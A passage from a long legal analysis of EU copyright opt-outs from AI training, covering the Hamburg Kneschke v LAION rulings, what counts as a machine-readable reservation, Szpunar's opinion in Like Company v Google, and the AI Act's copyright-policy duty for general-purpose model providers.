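Kneschke appealed, and the higher regional court rejected the appeal on 10 December 2025. Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the court's press release, shows that LAION won on both exceptions this time. The judges took the following steps on the general exception:

1. Comparing a picture with its caption is text and data mining, so section 44b can cover the download.
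2. Kneschke had used the agency to market the picture, so the agency's opt-out counts as Kneschke's own.
3. The agency's clause covers the download. It does not name text and data mining, but it forbids automated use of the site's content in general.
4. The clause is not machine-readable, so it has no effect and the exception applies.

The higher court accepted Kneschke's arguments about whose opt-out it was and what it covered, but ruled against him on its form, departing from the regional court's remarks. It required that software be able to interpret the text, not just capture it, so that an automated process leaves the protected content alone. Open Future calls this standard "machine-actionable".

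The judges drew the standard from the official explanation of the German statute. The German government wrote there that the rule is meant to let owners prohibit mining and also to let mining run automatically on online content, as it typically does. Mining can't run automatically if a person has to read each site's terms first. The Directive's recitals contain no such explanation, but Open Future thinks the court's reading fits the intention behind the requirement, which makes sense only if software can process the opt-outs.

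The difference is clear if one compares the agency's clause with a line in the Lyon photographer's robots.txt:

```
Disallow: /photos/
```

A crawler finds this line at a fixed address and can obey it without understanding French or English. To follow the agency's clause, the software would have to find the page with the terms, whose name and position vary from site to site. It would then have to pick out the relevant sentence, decide whether a ban on "scraping" includes comparing a picture with its caption, and apply the answer to an image file that may be on a different host. Any of these steps can fail. The higher court gave weight to the difficulty of deciding what the ban covered, because the clause did not mention mining and a machine would have needed to understand the text to see that mining was included.

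LAION had asked for an even stricter test, arguing in its written submission that software must be able to locate an opt-out, understand it and classify it correctly without any risk of error. No signal would reliably pass that test. Apple and the operators of the Duke website seem to have read the same robots.txt differently, even though robots.txt is the simplest signal there is. A workable standard has to tolerate some mistakes, but deciding how many is harder.

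### The wording of an opt-out

The higher court's remark about interpretation gives owners a reason to use the law's own terms. The Directive defines "text and data mining" for the whole EU. Paul Keller, who wrote Open Future's analysis and co-edits the IETF vocabulary, points out that most narrower terms have no shared definition. An owner who forbids "AI use" therefore lets each developer decide what that includes.

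Competing vocabularies make this harder. In September 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare added three categories to robots.txt: "ai-train", "ai-input" and "search". In December, a group supported mainly by US publishers released version 1.0 of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format for licence terms. RSL groups similar categories under broader ones, including "ai-all" for any use by AI systems and "all" for automated processing in general. Of these terms, "all" comes closest to text and data mining.

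In Kneschke's case, a machine-readable `train-ai=n` from the agency would not have covered LAION's caption check, but a TDMRep reservation would have. The higher court's test therefore has two separate requirements. Software must be able to act on the owner's signal, and the signal must cover what the software is doing.

### Which year's technology counts

Whether an opt-out is machine-readable depends on the technology available when the copying took place. The copying in Kneschke's case took place in the second half of 2021, before chatbots based on large language models were in general use, so the judges did not have to decide whether a program could understand the agency's clause today. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result if the download had happened in 2025.

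The same sentence on a website can therefore be ineffective on one date and binding on another. It is easy to argue that such sentences are binding today, because current language models can summarise a site's terms and identify whether they prohibit scraping. A developer also has to check the terms only once per site, however many pictures the site holds.

One objection is that a capable model may exist although scrapers do not use it. Img2dataset looks for a few fixed words in the header and includes no language model. If courts judge by what typical scrapers do, the industry can keep website terms ineffective by never reading them. But if the standard is the best technology available, a small research firm may be liable for missing a clause buried in a website's terms. A sensible middle position would be to ask what a developer of that size could reasonably run, but neither Hamburg court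 framed the question that way.

The other objection is that lists like LAION-5B omit the page addresses, so even an excellent language model working from such a list cannot find the terms it would need to read. LAION could more easily have found them in 2021, because it worked from Common Crawl's copies of the pages themselves.

Each download is a new copy, so whether an opt-out counts as machine-readable depends on the technology available at the time of that download. LAION's copy, made in 2021 to check the caption, is judged by the technology of 2021. If a company in Hamburg uses LAION's list to download Kneschke's picture in 2026, the technology of 2026 applies. A company that lawfully made its copy in 2021 has a good argument that it may keep it, because Article 4 allows miners to retain copies for as long as the mining requires.

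### Who has to prove what

German civil courts generally expect each party to prove the facts that support its own position. Kneschke therefore had to prove that he owned the picture and that LAION had copied it, while LAION had to prove the facts that brought it within an exception, such as the purpose of the download.

Either party could bear the burden of proof on the opt-out. A developer can argue that an opt-out takes away a permission granted by law, so the owner must prove that it existed. An owner can reply that the exception applies "on condition that" the owner has not reserved the use, so the developer must also prove there was no opt-out. The wording of Article 4 favours the owner, but usually only the owner knows what the site said years ago, and only the developer knows which software it ran.

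This matters in practice because a website's terms and robots.txt change often, and the site keeps no record of earlier versions. The photographer in Lyon would be wise to keep dated copies of her files and server logs. Common Crawl's archive, which Liu and colleagues used to trace two years of changes in robots.txt, might serve as independent evidence for the sites it covers. If the dispute is about an opt-out written in ordinary prose, somebody would also have to show what software could interpret in the relevant year, and an expert's opinion on that could cost more than a single photograph is worth.

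### The appeal to the Federal Court of Justice

The higher court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe, Germany's highest civil court. According to heise's *AI Training*, the judges' reasons were that no top court had yet ruled on copyright and AI training, and that the questions were important beyond this case. The Federal Court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reopen the facts.

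dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) announced the hearing for 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date for the decision. Until then the higher court's judgment is not final.

The decision may not settle what "machine-readable" means. LAION won on two independent grounds, so Kneschke has to defeat both. If the federal judges agree that LAION is a research organisation, they can dismiss the appeal without addressing the agency's terms. They could also send questions about the Directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on EU law. That would delay the answer, but it would then apply in every member state, not just Germany.

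### Rulings in Amsterdam and Denmark

Two other national courts had examined the form of an Article 4 opt-out before the Hamburg appeal and reached quite different conclusions. Neither case was about AI training.

In late 2024 the Amsterdam District Court decided *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, a dispute between a newspaper publisher and an online news service. Open Future reports that the court required opt-outs to be ones that automated systems can detect and process in practice, but did not require any particular technical standard. The Hamburg higher court applied a similar test a year later.

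The Danish Maritime and Commercial Court took a much looser view in October 2025 in *BoligPortal v ReData*, a case the law firm Garrigues contrasts with the Dutch one. The owner had prohibited scraping and data mining in a policy on a publicly accessible web page, and the court held that such a statement could be an "appropriate" opt-out. Open Future says the court in effect treated any public text on the web as machine-readable.

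The Danish approach is much easier for small owners. A photographer who has never heard of robots.txt can write one sentence on her website and rely on it, and most of the artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed had never heard of it. The approach also gives effect to the recital's mention of terms and conditions. But it leaves "machine-readable" with almost no meaning. Software can load any web page, so the only opt-outs that would fail are those made offline, such as on paper or by letter. The legislators presumably meant the requirement to exclude more than that.

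Each court interprets its own country's version of the same article, so until the CJEU rules, a company that scrapes from a server in Denmark may be bound by an opt-out sentence that a company in Hamburg could have ignored in 2021.

### Szpunar's opinion in Like Company v Google

Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news portals, brought the first case about generative AI to reach the CJEU. It says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models, and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them in its answers between June 2023 and May 2024. According to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the dispute concerns chatbot responses whose text was partly identical to the publisher's website. A Budapest court referred four questions to the CJEU, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

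On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General at the CJEU, advised its judges not to answer the questions about training. There is no evidence that Gemini's developers trained it on Like Company's articles. The publisher also relies on a special right that EU law gives the press over the online use of articles, and training is not an online use. The judges often follow an Advocate General's opinion but do not have to.

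Szpunar answered the training questions anyway, for completeness, but warned that some of his views may change in later cases (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). His answers matter to photographers because Article 4 applies to pictures as well as press articles.

The opinion treats training as involving the copying of works, and concludes that the general exception usually allows that copying. Opponents of this reading invoke the three-step test in international copyright law, which permits exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably harm the owner. An illustrator could argue that image generators fail the test because they compete with the illustrator for commissions. Szpunar does not think the test changes the result. The opt-out makes this view easier to accept, since an owner who wants to sell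 training licences can withdraw the work first. If the exception did not cover training, developers would need permission for every picture and owners would have no need to opt out.

*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article for IT professionals, summarises the conditions. A developer must have lawful access, so it may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, or get around technical protection. It must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar names robots.txt as a common way to opt out and expressly includes Google-Extended. An opt-out in a website's terms can also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Szpunar would prefer uniform standards and expects them to come. Copyright owners are supposed to check whether developers comply by using the summaries of training data that the EU AI Act requires from providers of large models.

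This position on website terms falls between those of the two Hamburg courts. Szpunar accepts the regional court's idea that prose can be machine-readable, but adds a condition that resembles the higher court's test. The word "current" also matches the higher court's view that machine-readability depends on the technology of the day. By referring to crawlers, Szpunar seems to mean what scraping software can do, not what the best language model could do in a laboratory. It is unclear how a court would measure this. Somebody would have to test several crawlers on a sample of terms and decide what share of correct readings is "reliable".

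Szpunar also accepts Google-Extended, which addresses a single company, so he apparently sees no problem with an opt-out that one developer must respect and others may overlook. On that view, the token that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to honour should be at least as good, because it is not limited to one company and four large ones support it. Those four can hardly claim that their software is unable to read it.

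Szpunar gave more attention to the chatbot's answers. The CJEU's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), describes two situations in which an answer based on a retrieved article may infringe the publisher's right. In one, the chatbot gained access to the article unlawfully, for example by getting past a paywall. In the other, the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

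The first situation is relevant to images too, because it concerns effective technical measures against access or extraction. A firewall that blocks scrapers is much more likely to qualify as such a measure than a robots.txt file, whose own standard states that it is not a form of access control. An owner who can afford a firewall therefore has reason to use one alongside robots.txt.

The CJEU is deliberating and has not set a date for its judgment. Its answers will bind courts throughout the EU that face a similar question. However, if the judges follow Szpunar's advice and decline to answer the training questions, the judgment may not cover opt-outs, and his remarks on robots.txt and website terms would remain one adviser's opinion.

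### Which of the photographer's signals would count

Suppose the photographer in Lyon adds a third opt-out, a sentence in French in her site's terms that prohibits text and data mining. The table applies each view to a company that copies the footbridge photo from her site today. Only Szpunar has expressly approved robots.txt, so most of the entries are inferences from the tests.

| View | robots.txt rule that covers the scraper | Data Mining field set to "prohibited" | Sentence in the website's terms |
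|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg regional court, 2024 | Probably valid | Probably valid | Valid, as the court suggested |
| Hamburg higher court, 2025 | Probably valid | Probably valid | Invalid in 2021, open today |
| Amsterdam District Court, 2024 | Probably valid | Probably valid | Valid only if software can detect and process it |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, 2025 | Probably valid | Probably valid | Valid |
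| Szpunar, 2026 | Valid | Probably valid | Valid if current crawlers reliably understand it |

Her current robots.txt names only CCBot and GPTBot, so none of its rules apply to a scraper with another name. A company that runs such a scraper could say that she reserved her rights only against Common Crawl and OpenAI. She could answer that Article 4 depends on whether the owner has reserved the use of the work and doesn't require her to list every possible user. But under the Hamburg and Amsterdam tests, the other company's software has to be able to act on the opt-out, and software that follows the robots.txt standard would treat scraping her site as allowed. A general rule for all crawlers would close the gap, but it would also remove her from search results. The training token and tdmrep.json would both avoid that problem.

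The noai header has no formal standard behind it, and its wording does not mention mining. But img2dataset has skipped images with this header by default for years, which is unusually good evidence that an automated process can act on it. A developer who switched the check off would find it hard to convince a German court that the header was not machine-readable.

Software can easily read the Data Mining field's fixed values, and the recital mentions metadata by name. But software has to download the picture before it can read the field, and Kneschke complained about the download itself. A developer who reads the field and immediately deletes the picture could probably rely on another EU exception, which covers temporary technical copies, but one who keeps the picture could not. The field is therefore a weak defence against downloads made to check captions, but a better one against training.

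Her sentence in the terms takes little effort to write and can only help, especially if she puts the words "text and data mining" near the beginning. She should not rely on it alone outside Denmark.

### Why an opt-out doesn't bind a research body

An opt-out does not affect an organisation that qualifies under Article 3, because that article has no opt-out clause. Under the final paragraph of Article 4, reprinted in IPPT's *Article 4*, the provision does not affect the application of Article 3. An owner who opts out therefore removes the work from the general exception but not from the research exception. The Directive also makes any contract term that contradicts Article 3 unenforceable. LAION would therefore have won even if the agency's ban on bots had been clearly machine-readable.

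The next question in the dispute is who counts as a research organisation. Under the Directive, scientific research must be the body's main aim or part of its educational work. The body must also operate without profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or serve a public-interest mission recognised by a member state. In addition, no company with decisive influence over the body may have preferential access to its results. This last condition is meant to stop companies from setting up an institute to do their scraping.

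Kneschke objected that commercial developers use LAION's dataset, but the higher court rejected this argument. It regarded creating the dataset as applied research because the procedure was methodical and verifiable and aimed at gaining knowledge later. Commercial firms may use the dataset, but so may everyone else, and no private company had a decisive influence on LAION. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, a law firm's case summary, describes the research exception as broad and unrestricted.

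Photographers have good reason to dislike this outcome. LAION's work made it much easier to train commercial image generators on their pictures, and their opt-outs did not prevent it. The judges looked at each copy separately, which the wording of the law supports. A court that looked at the whole chain might conclude that the research exception was being used for the first step of a commercial process. The exception protects LAION's temporary download, but not a company that later downloads the same picture from the same address to train a product. That company has to rely on Article 4 and respect the opt-outs it finds.

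Both exceptions require lawful access, so a research institute has no right to pictures behind a password. For the photographer, the practical difference between the two articles is that she can keep the footbridge photo out of a research dataset only by blocking access to it, and then her customers can't see it either.

### The copy without a signal

The platform's copy is a harder case because it has no opt-out from her. She could argue that Article 4 refers to reserving the use of "works", and that the footbridge photo is one work, however many copies exist, whose use she has reserved on her own site. On this reading, a company that takes the photo from the platform has to respect an opt-out it has never seen.

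The Hamburg higher court's test weighs against her argument, because a process that visits only the platform cannot find a reservation on another website and so cannot use it to exclude the picture. A court that follows Hamburg or Amsterdam would probably reject the argument, and even the Danish court dealt with a policy on the owner's own site. An EU fingerprint registry might change this.

The platform may give her some protection if its robots.txt bans AI crawlers from the whole site. The higher court treated the agency's opt-out as Kneschke's because he had chosen the agency to market the pictures. Here the client, not the photographer, chose the platform and presumably gave it a licence to show the photo. The regional court's remark that a licence holder can make a valid reservation might cover the platform, and a developer who ignores the ban would be taking a risk. But she would lose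 that protection if the platform later lifted the ban.

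## The EU AI Act and opt-outs for models trained abroad

A company that trains an image generator on servers in Texas normally makes its copies outside the EU, so Article 4 of the Copyright Directive and its opt-out do not govern them. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, instead requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Under Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, this duty covers models trained anywhere in the world, but lawyers disagree about whether a recital can extend it that far.

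### A policy for respecting opt-outs

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rights reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, a reply to a resolution of March 2026, adds that providers need the owner's permission to mine a work that has a valid opt-out.

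The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs, which is weaker than a ban on using opted-out works. A provider that runs a sensible system but misses an opted-out photo has probably still met the duty. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, checks whether the policy exists and works, but under Recital 108 it does not review the training data work by work.

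The duty also covers open models, which anyone may download and modify free of charge. The Act exempts their providers from some documentation rules but not from the copyright policy requirement. This matters for images because Stable Diffusion and several of its successors are open models.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €300 billion could be fined up to €9 billion. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, though fines must be proportionate. The Commission can also order a provider to take a model off the EU market.

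The Commission's powers to enforce this duty began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duty itself. No provider seems to have been fined for ignoring an opt-out so far, which is unsurprising because providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's guidelines also don't require them to retrain these models where that is impossible. The provider of an image generator released in 2024 may therefore never have to retrain it without the photos whose owners had opted out.

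### When an image generator counts as general-purpose

In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission largely settled that "general-purpose" models can include image generators as well as chatbots. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A text-to-image model above that threshold qualifies because people can use it to make many different pictures.

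The threshold is not trivial for image models, which need much less computation than large chatbots. According to its model card, the first version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, each of which performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The upper limit is therefore

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.7 × 10²³

Chips in real training runs reach perhaps a third to a half of their top speed, which puts the actual figure at roughly 6 to 8 × 10²², a little under the threshold. Larger recent generators are more likely to exceed it. The threshold is only a guide, so the AI Office could still treat a model below it as general-purpose if the model was unusually versatile.

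A classifier that recognises bridges, or a model like CLIP that matches images with text, falls outside the guidelines' test because it generates nothing, however many photos its developer used. Most fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on its own selection of data, also falls outside the test. The company becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. A studio that tunes an open image generator on a few thousand scraped photos will use far less than that.

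### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Article 53 does not list the opt-out signals a provider must recognise. The European Commission left that to a voluntary Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, which has a chapter on copyright. Providers who sign the code can use it to show that they comply, and those who don't must show compliance another way. The Commission says the AI Office supervises both groups.

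The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, calls the general promise to have a copyright policy "fairly loose". Measure 1.3, on crawling, is more specific. Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank's reply to a Commission survey, reprints the full text, in which signatories make two commitments:

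1. They use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 defines it, and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for both AI providers and owners.
2. They identify and respect other suitable machine-readable protocols. A protocol qualifies if a recognised standards body has adopted it. It also qualifies if it is state-of-the-art, technically workable, widely adopted by owners, and generally agreed in a process that the EU organises.

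Signatories also publish which crawlers they use and how those crawlers treat robots.txt, and they notify owners of changes through a web feed or something similar. If this had been in place earlier, owners might have learned sooner that Applebot follows rules written for Google's crawler.

The Code's commitments apply when signatories crawl the web themselves or have someone crawl it for them, but not to content that a third party scraped on its own account. For that content, the Code contains only a reminder that EU copyright law still applies, and that law offers little protection if the training happens outside the EU.

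Lists of links like LAION-5B are different, because a developer who uses one has to fetch the pictures itself. A program that does this for training is arguably a web crawler within the meaning of Measure 1.3. The img2dataset documentation doesn't mention checking robots.txt, so a signatory who ran the tool with its default settings would probably break the commitment to follow robots.txt, even though the tool respects noai.

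The first commitment is also narrower than it looks. The Lyon photographer's file names only CCBot and GPTBot, so a signatory whose crawler has another name could copy her whole site and still keep the commitment. The shared training token doesn't name any crawler, so RFC 9309 alone gives no one a reason to obey it. Four companies have promised to honour the token voluntarily, and if the IETF adopted it, their signatures would also bind them to do so.

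### Who did not sign

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Both companies make image generators. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, but not Midjourney or Stability AI.

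A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 53(1)(c), but the AI Office then has no agreed standard for judging whether it does. To show that ignoring robots.txt, for example, breaches the Act, the Office would have to argue from the words "state-of-the-art technologies". That should be easy for robots.txt but difficult for a signal that almost nobody uses.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, argues that an opt-out system works only with clear criteria for a valid reservation, which in practice means requiring standardised, machine-readable reservations. Biga thinks the EU's opt-out reduces economic growth somewhat compared with an unlimited exception, but prefers it to a system in which developers need a licence for every work.

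### Seven candidates and no list

The second commitment in Measure 1.3 means little until somebody decides which protocols qualify. The Commission opened a survey on this on 1 December 2025. It planned to follow the survey with an online information session, a workshop on its draft assessment and a second workshop to reach general agreement, and then to publish a list. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports that the Commission would review the list at least every two years and expected non-signatory providers to respect the protocols too. The Commission extended the survey's deadline from 9 to 23 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on guidance on machine-readable opt-out protocols* (2026).

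The Commission asked about seven protocols, which it took from a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office. Open Future gave a frank account of the five it knew:

| Candidate | Where the opt-out sits | Open Future's view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | On the website | Refers directly to Article 4(3), but offers few choices; limited use, mainly by news publishers close to its development |
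| C2PA assertions on text and data mining | In a signed record inside the file | Mature and flexible, but easily stripped; limited use |
| ai.txt | On the website | Apparently no longer maintained |
| Do Not Train registry | In Spawning's database | Several million entries early on; no longer open to the public |
| TDM.ai | In a registry that recognises content by its fingerprint | Strong idea that survives stripping, but not yet in use |
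| JPEG Trust, version 2 | In the image's metadata | No experience with it |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | With Valunode, an Estonian company | No experience with it |

Two of the seven had apparently gone dormant before the survey closed. This affects anyone who entered images in the Do Not Train registry, because its several million entries are no use if developers can't look them up. None of the other five is close to being "widely adopted by rightsholders".

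The seven candidates also leave out the signals that photographers are most likely to have used. IPTC's Data Mining field is missing, which helps explain why the picture agencies lobbied for that field. The noai header is missing too, although img2dataset obeys it by default.

The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026. The Commission then published a summary report, which CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) calls an important step in a continuing discussion. CEPIC's summary of the survey, *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, reports strong disagreement. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, the blog of the technology companies' association CCIA, participants of all kinds objected at the workshop, and the Commission then postponed the second one.

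CCIA considers none of the seven protocols fit for purpose. It singles out TDMRep and the C2PA-based assertions, which it says have received particular attention from the Commission. French publishers developed TDMRep, and CCIA fears that a small group of interested parties could later add new demands to it without outside control. CCIA also objects that TDMRep's policy files let an owner state a "duty to compensate" that no crawler can act on. It argues that the Commission, which is not a standards body, may only help others to agree and should leave the matter to the IETF.

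The complaint about TDMRep's governance is fair, but it also applies to some extent to the IETF. The IETF's process is open, but engineers from Google and Anthropic wrote the two competing proposals for stating a training preference in robots.txt. Work on a shared vocabulary has been under way since early 2025, so owners who are told to wait for the IETF may wait a long time.

CCIA also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops while admitting those of copyright owners. The survey's list of eligible participants confirms this, but it also includes AI providers, and the Commission invited every signatory of the Code by default, so the biggest companies could speak without their association. Excluding the associations was harder on small developers, who rarely have staff to spare for such meetings.

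*Key Issues* (2026), which the licensing organisation Creative Commons submitted to another Commission consultation, still recorded "No agreed standard" on 19 October 2026. No list seems to have appeared since. Creative Commons proposes that the EU develop a standard and a registry of opt-outs, and complains that AI developers do not even respect robots.txt.

The seven protocols, or any other signal, can still have legal effect without a list. Measure 1.3 leaves owners free to opt out in any appropriate way, and Article 53(1)(c) refers to reservations under Article 4(3) as a whole. The photographer's tdmrep.json may therefore be a valid reservation that a signatory can overlook without breaching the Code. The AI Office could still object that reading a small file at a fixed address is well within the state of the art.

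### What the public summary would tell her

An owner who suspects that a provider ignored an opt-out first needs to know what the provider trained on. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a summary of the training content, and the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. According to the Commission, a provider describes its public and private datasets and names every large public one. For scraped content, it lists its crawlers' names, the period of collection, the type of content and the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

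If two providers each scraped three million domains, a big company would have to list 300,000 of them and a small one only 1,000. The ranking goes by the amount of content, and many domains supply only a few files, so a portfolio site with several hundred photos might just make the longer list, but it would not make the shorter one. The social platform would probably appear on both, but the listing wouldn't show whether the provider took the footbridge photo or some of the millions of other pictures there.

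The named datasets may be more useful. If a summary mentions a LAION list, the photographer or someone helping her can search it for the addresses of her images. A match would not prove that the provider used the picture, because the download may have failed or the provider may have filtered the list.

The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that providers answer owners who ask about specific domains. Such an answer would settle most of an owner's doubts. Szpunar relies on the summaries to let owners check compliance, but without these answers the owner of a small site can learn very little from them.

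### The market-access argument

Copyright is territorial, so French law does not cover a copy that a company stores in Texas. Milejska (2026) examines the EU's two regulations on cross-border disputes. Under Rome II, a court applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. If a photographer asks a French court to protect her French copyright, the court has to find an act in France. Brussels I bis decides which courts may hear a case, and it largely leaves cases against defendants from outside the EU to each country's own rules. She might therefore have trouble finding a European court to hear her case against the Texas company.

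Under Recital 106, any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a copyright policy, "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2024) explains that the recital aims to keep a "level playing field". Otherwise a company could train in a country with looser rules and then compete in the EU against companies that had respected the opt-outs.

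On this view, the EU is setting a condition for entry to its own market. It has long set such conditions for physical goods, including on how producers abroad make them. In 2016 the CJEU held that the EU's ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals could cover tests done outside the EU if the seller relied on the results to prove the product safe for the EU market. The ban kept those products off the EU market but did not make animal testing illegal in other countries.

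### The objection from territoriality

Critics argue that Article 53(1)(c) only requires providers to have a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", which is territorially limited. EU copyright law places no requirements on a Texas company's training in Texas, so the company could comply with an empty policy. On this view, Recital 106 cannot add a duty that the article doesn't contain, because the CJEU has repeatedly held that recitals have no binding force and cannot change the meaning of the articles they introduce.

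The cosmetics comparison is also weaker here because legislators put the cosmetics ban in the articles themselves. They could have written "wherever the training takes place" into Article 53 of the AI Act if they had wanted to do the same for AI training.

Quintais (2025) describes the resulting uncertainty in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. Under copyright law, acts such as training are mainly governed by the law of the place where they occur, whereas the AI Act covers any model available to users in the EU and is meant to reach training elsewhere. Peukert (2026), in lecture slides, likewise contrasts "strict territoriality" with the AI Act's recital on training abroad and asks whether it is a valid argument at all.

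Supporters of applying the duty to models trained abroad have three replies. First, although a recital can't contradict an article, it can help a court choose between possible readings, and Article 53(1)(c) allows more than one. Second, that article expressly requires providers to identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, and a photographer in Lyon makes her reservation there, wherever the scraper is. Third, a duty that covered only training inside the EU would burden European companies and hardly affect the large American and Chinese ones that the legislators must have had in mind.

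The second reply is the least convincing. A reservation under Article 4(3) removes a work from an EU exception, and a company in Texas doesn't rely on that exception. To respect the reservation there, the company would have to treat it as a free-standing ban, which would give the opt-out more force in Texas than it has against LAION in Hamburg. The first and third replies are better, because courts regularly read EU legislation in the light of its purpose, and Recital 106 states that purpose unusually clearly.

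The AI Office can probably require a provider from Texas to have a policy that covers its training in Texas. A provider that breached this requirement would face a fine or lose access to the EU market, but its copies would not become infringements of French copyright. Much of the objection is to treating those copies as infringements, which Recital 106 doesn't require.

Members of the European Parliament want to go further. *Copyright and wrong*, a set of slides on the Axel Voss report that led to the March 2026 resolution, summarises the report's position that placing a model on the EU market should trigger compliance wherever the model was trained. According to the slides, this mirrors a "controversial reading" of Article 53(1)(c). The request suggests that the present text is less clear than members would like, though they may be asking, as a precaution, for what it already requires. The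 Commission's reply confirms that the duty applies to everyone who places a model on the EU market, but does not mention where the model was trained.

*Like Company v Google* may not resolve the matter either. Part of Szpunar's opinion addresses whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU, but he advised the judges not to answer the questions it falls under. A court may first have to decide the issue when a provider appeals against a fine.

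### Outputs that reach France

Copyright law does reach some acts that begin abroad. *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, describes an earlier opinion by Szpunar about television programmes streamed over the internet. The broadcaster had aimed them at a country outside the EU, but Szpunar thought a member state's copyright law could apply if people in that state could watch them. The case ended before the judges ruled.

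This helps with pictures that an image generator shows to users in France, but not with the training copy, which sits on a server in Texas where no member of the public sees it. If the generator produced a near-copy of the footbridge photo for a customer in Paris, the photographer could invoke French copyright wherever the training had taken place. Biga thinks it may be more effective to protect creators at the output stage than at the training stage. This is little consolation for a photographer, since a generator can learn from thousands of bridge photos and take over the market for them without reproducing one.

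### Who remains outside

Article 53 applies to companies that place a model on the EU market. When Common Crawl and LAION build their collections, they supply data rather than models, so Article 53 doesn't cover that work, no matter how many image generators depend on it. Only copyright law governs it, and in LAION's case the research exception applies despite the opt-out. The Act also excludes models developed solely for scientific research.

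A company can also avoid the duty by staying out of the EU. But if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. That company then needs a copyright policy for training it had nothing to do with, and the original developer may be unwilling to share the training records.

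Suppose a company in Texas downloads the footbridge photo from the photographer's site and stores it on a server there. The table shows what happens under different arrangements, taking Recital 106 at its word and assuming that the model is large enough to count as general-purpose:

| Where the company trains and sells | Does EU copyright law cover the training copy? | Who has the duty under Article 53(1)(c)? |
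|---|---|---|
| Trains in Texas, sells in France | No | The Texas company |
| Trains in Texas, sells only in the United States | No | Nobody |
| Trains in Texas and excludes the EU, but a French firm builds the model into its app | No | The French firm |
| Moves the photo to a server in Lyon, trains there, sells only in the United States | Yes | Nobody |

In the first row, the photographer benefits only if the company's policy recognises her signal. If the company signed the Code, it has promised to follow robots.txt, but that doesn't help her because her robots.txt file doesn't mention its crawler. She would do better with the training token or tdmrep.json, but neither is yet part of any commitment under the Code, and neither would cover the copy on the social platform.

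If the Texas company ignored a photographer's valid opt-out, she could not sue it under the AI Act, which gives copyright owners no claim for damages. Any fine would go to the EU, not to her. She can alert the AI Office, though only companies that build on a general-purpose model have a formal right under the Act to complain about it. If the company has signed the Code's copyright chapter, it must name a contact for copyright owners and accept their complaints. Some member states let businesses sue a competitor that gains an advantage by breaking market rules. She might try this if she has lost commissions to an image generator, but a court would first have to accept that Article 53 is such a rule.

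## Photographs of people: data protection law and Clearview AI

A person who appears in a photograph has rights over its use that are separate from copyright. In the EU, these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the UK kept a very similar version after Brexit. Suppose the photographer in Lyon also takes a portrait of a baker standing on the footbridge and publishes it on her site, with the name of his bakery as alt-text. She owns the copyright, so she chooses the opt-outs, but the baker can still object when a company uses the picture.

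### Why a face counts as personal data

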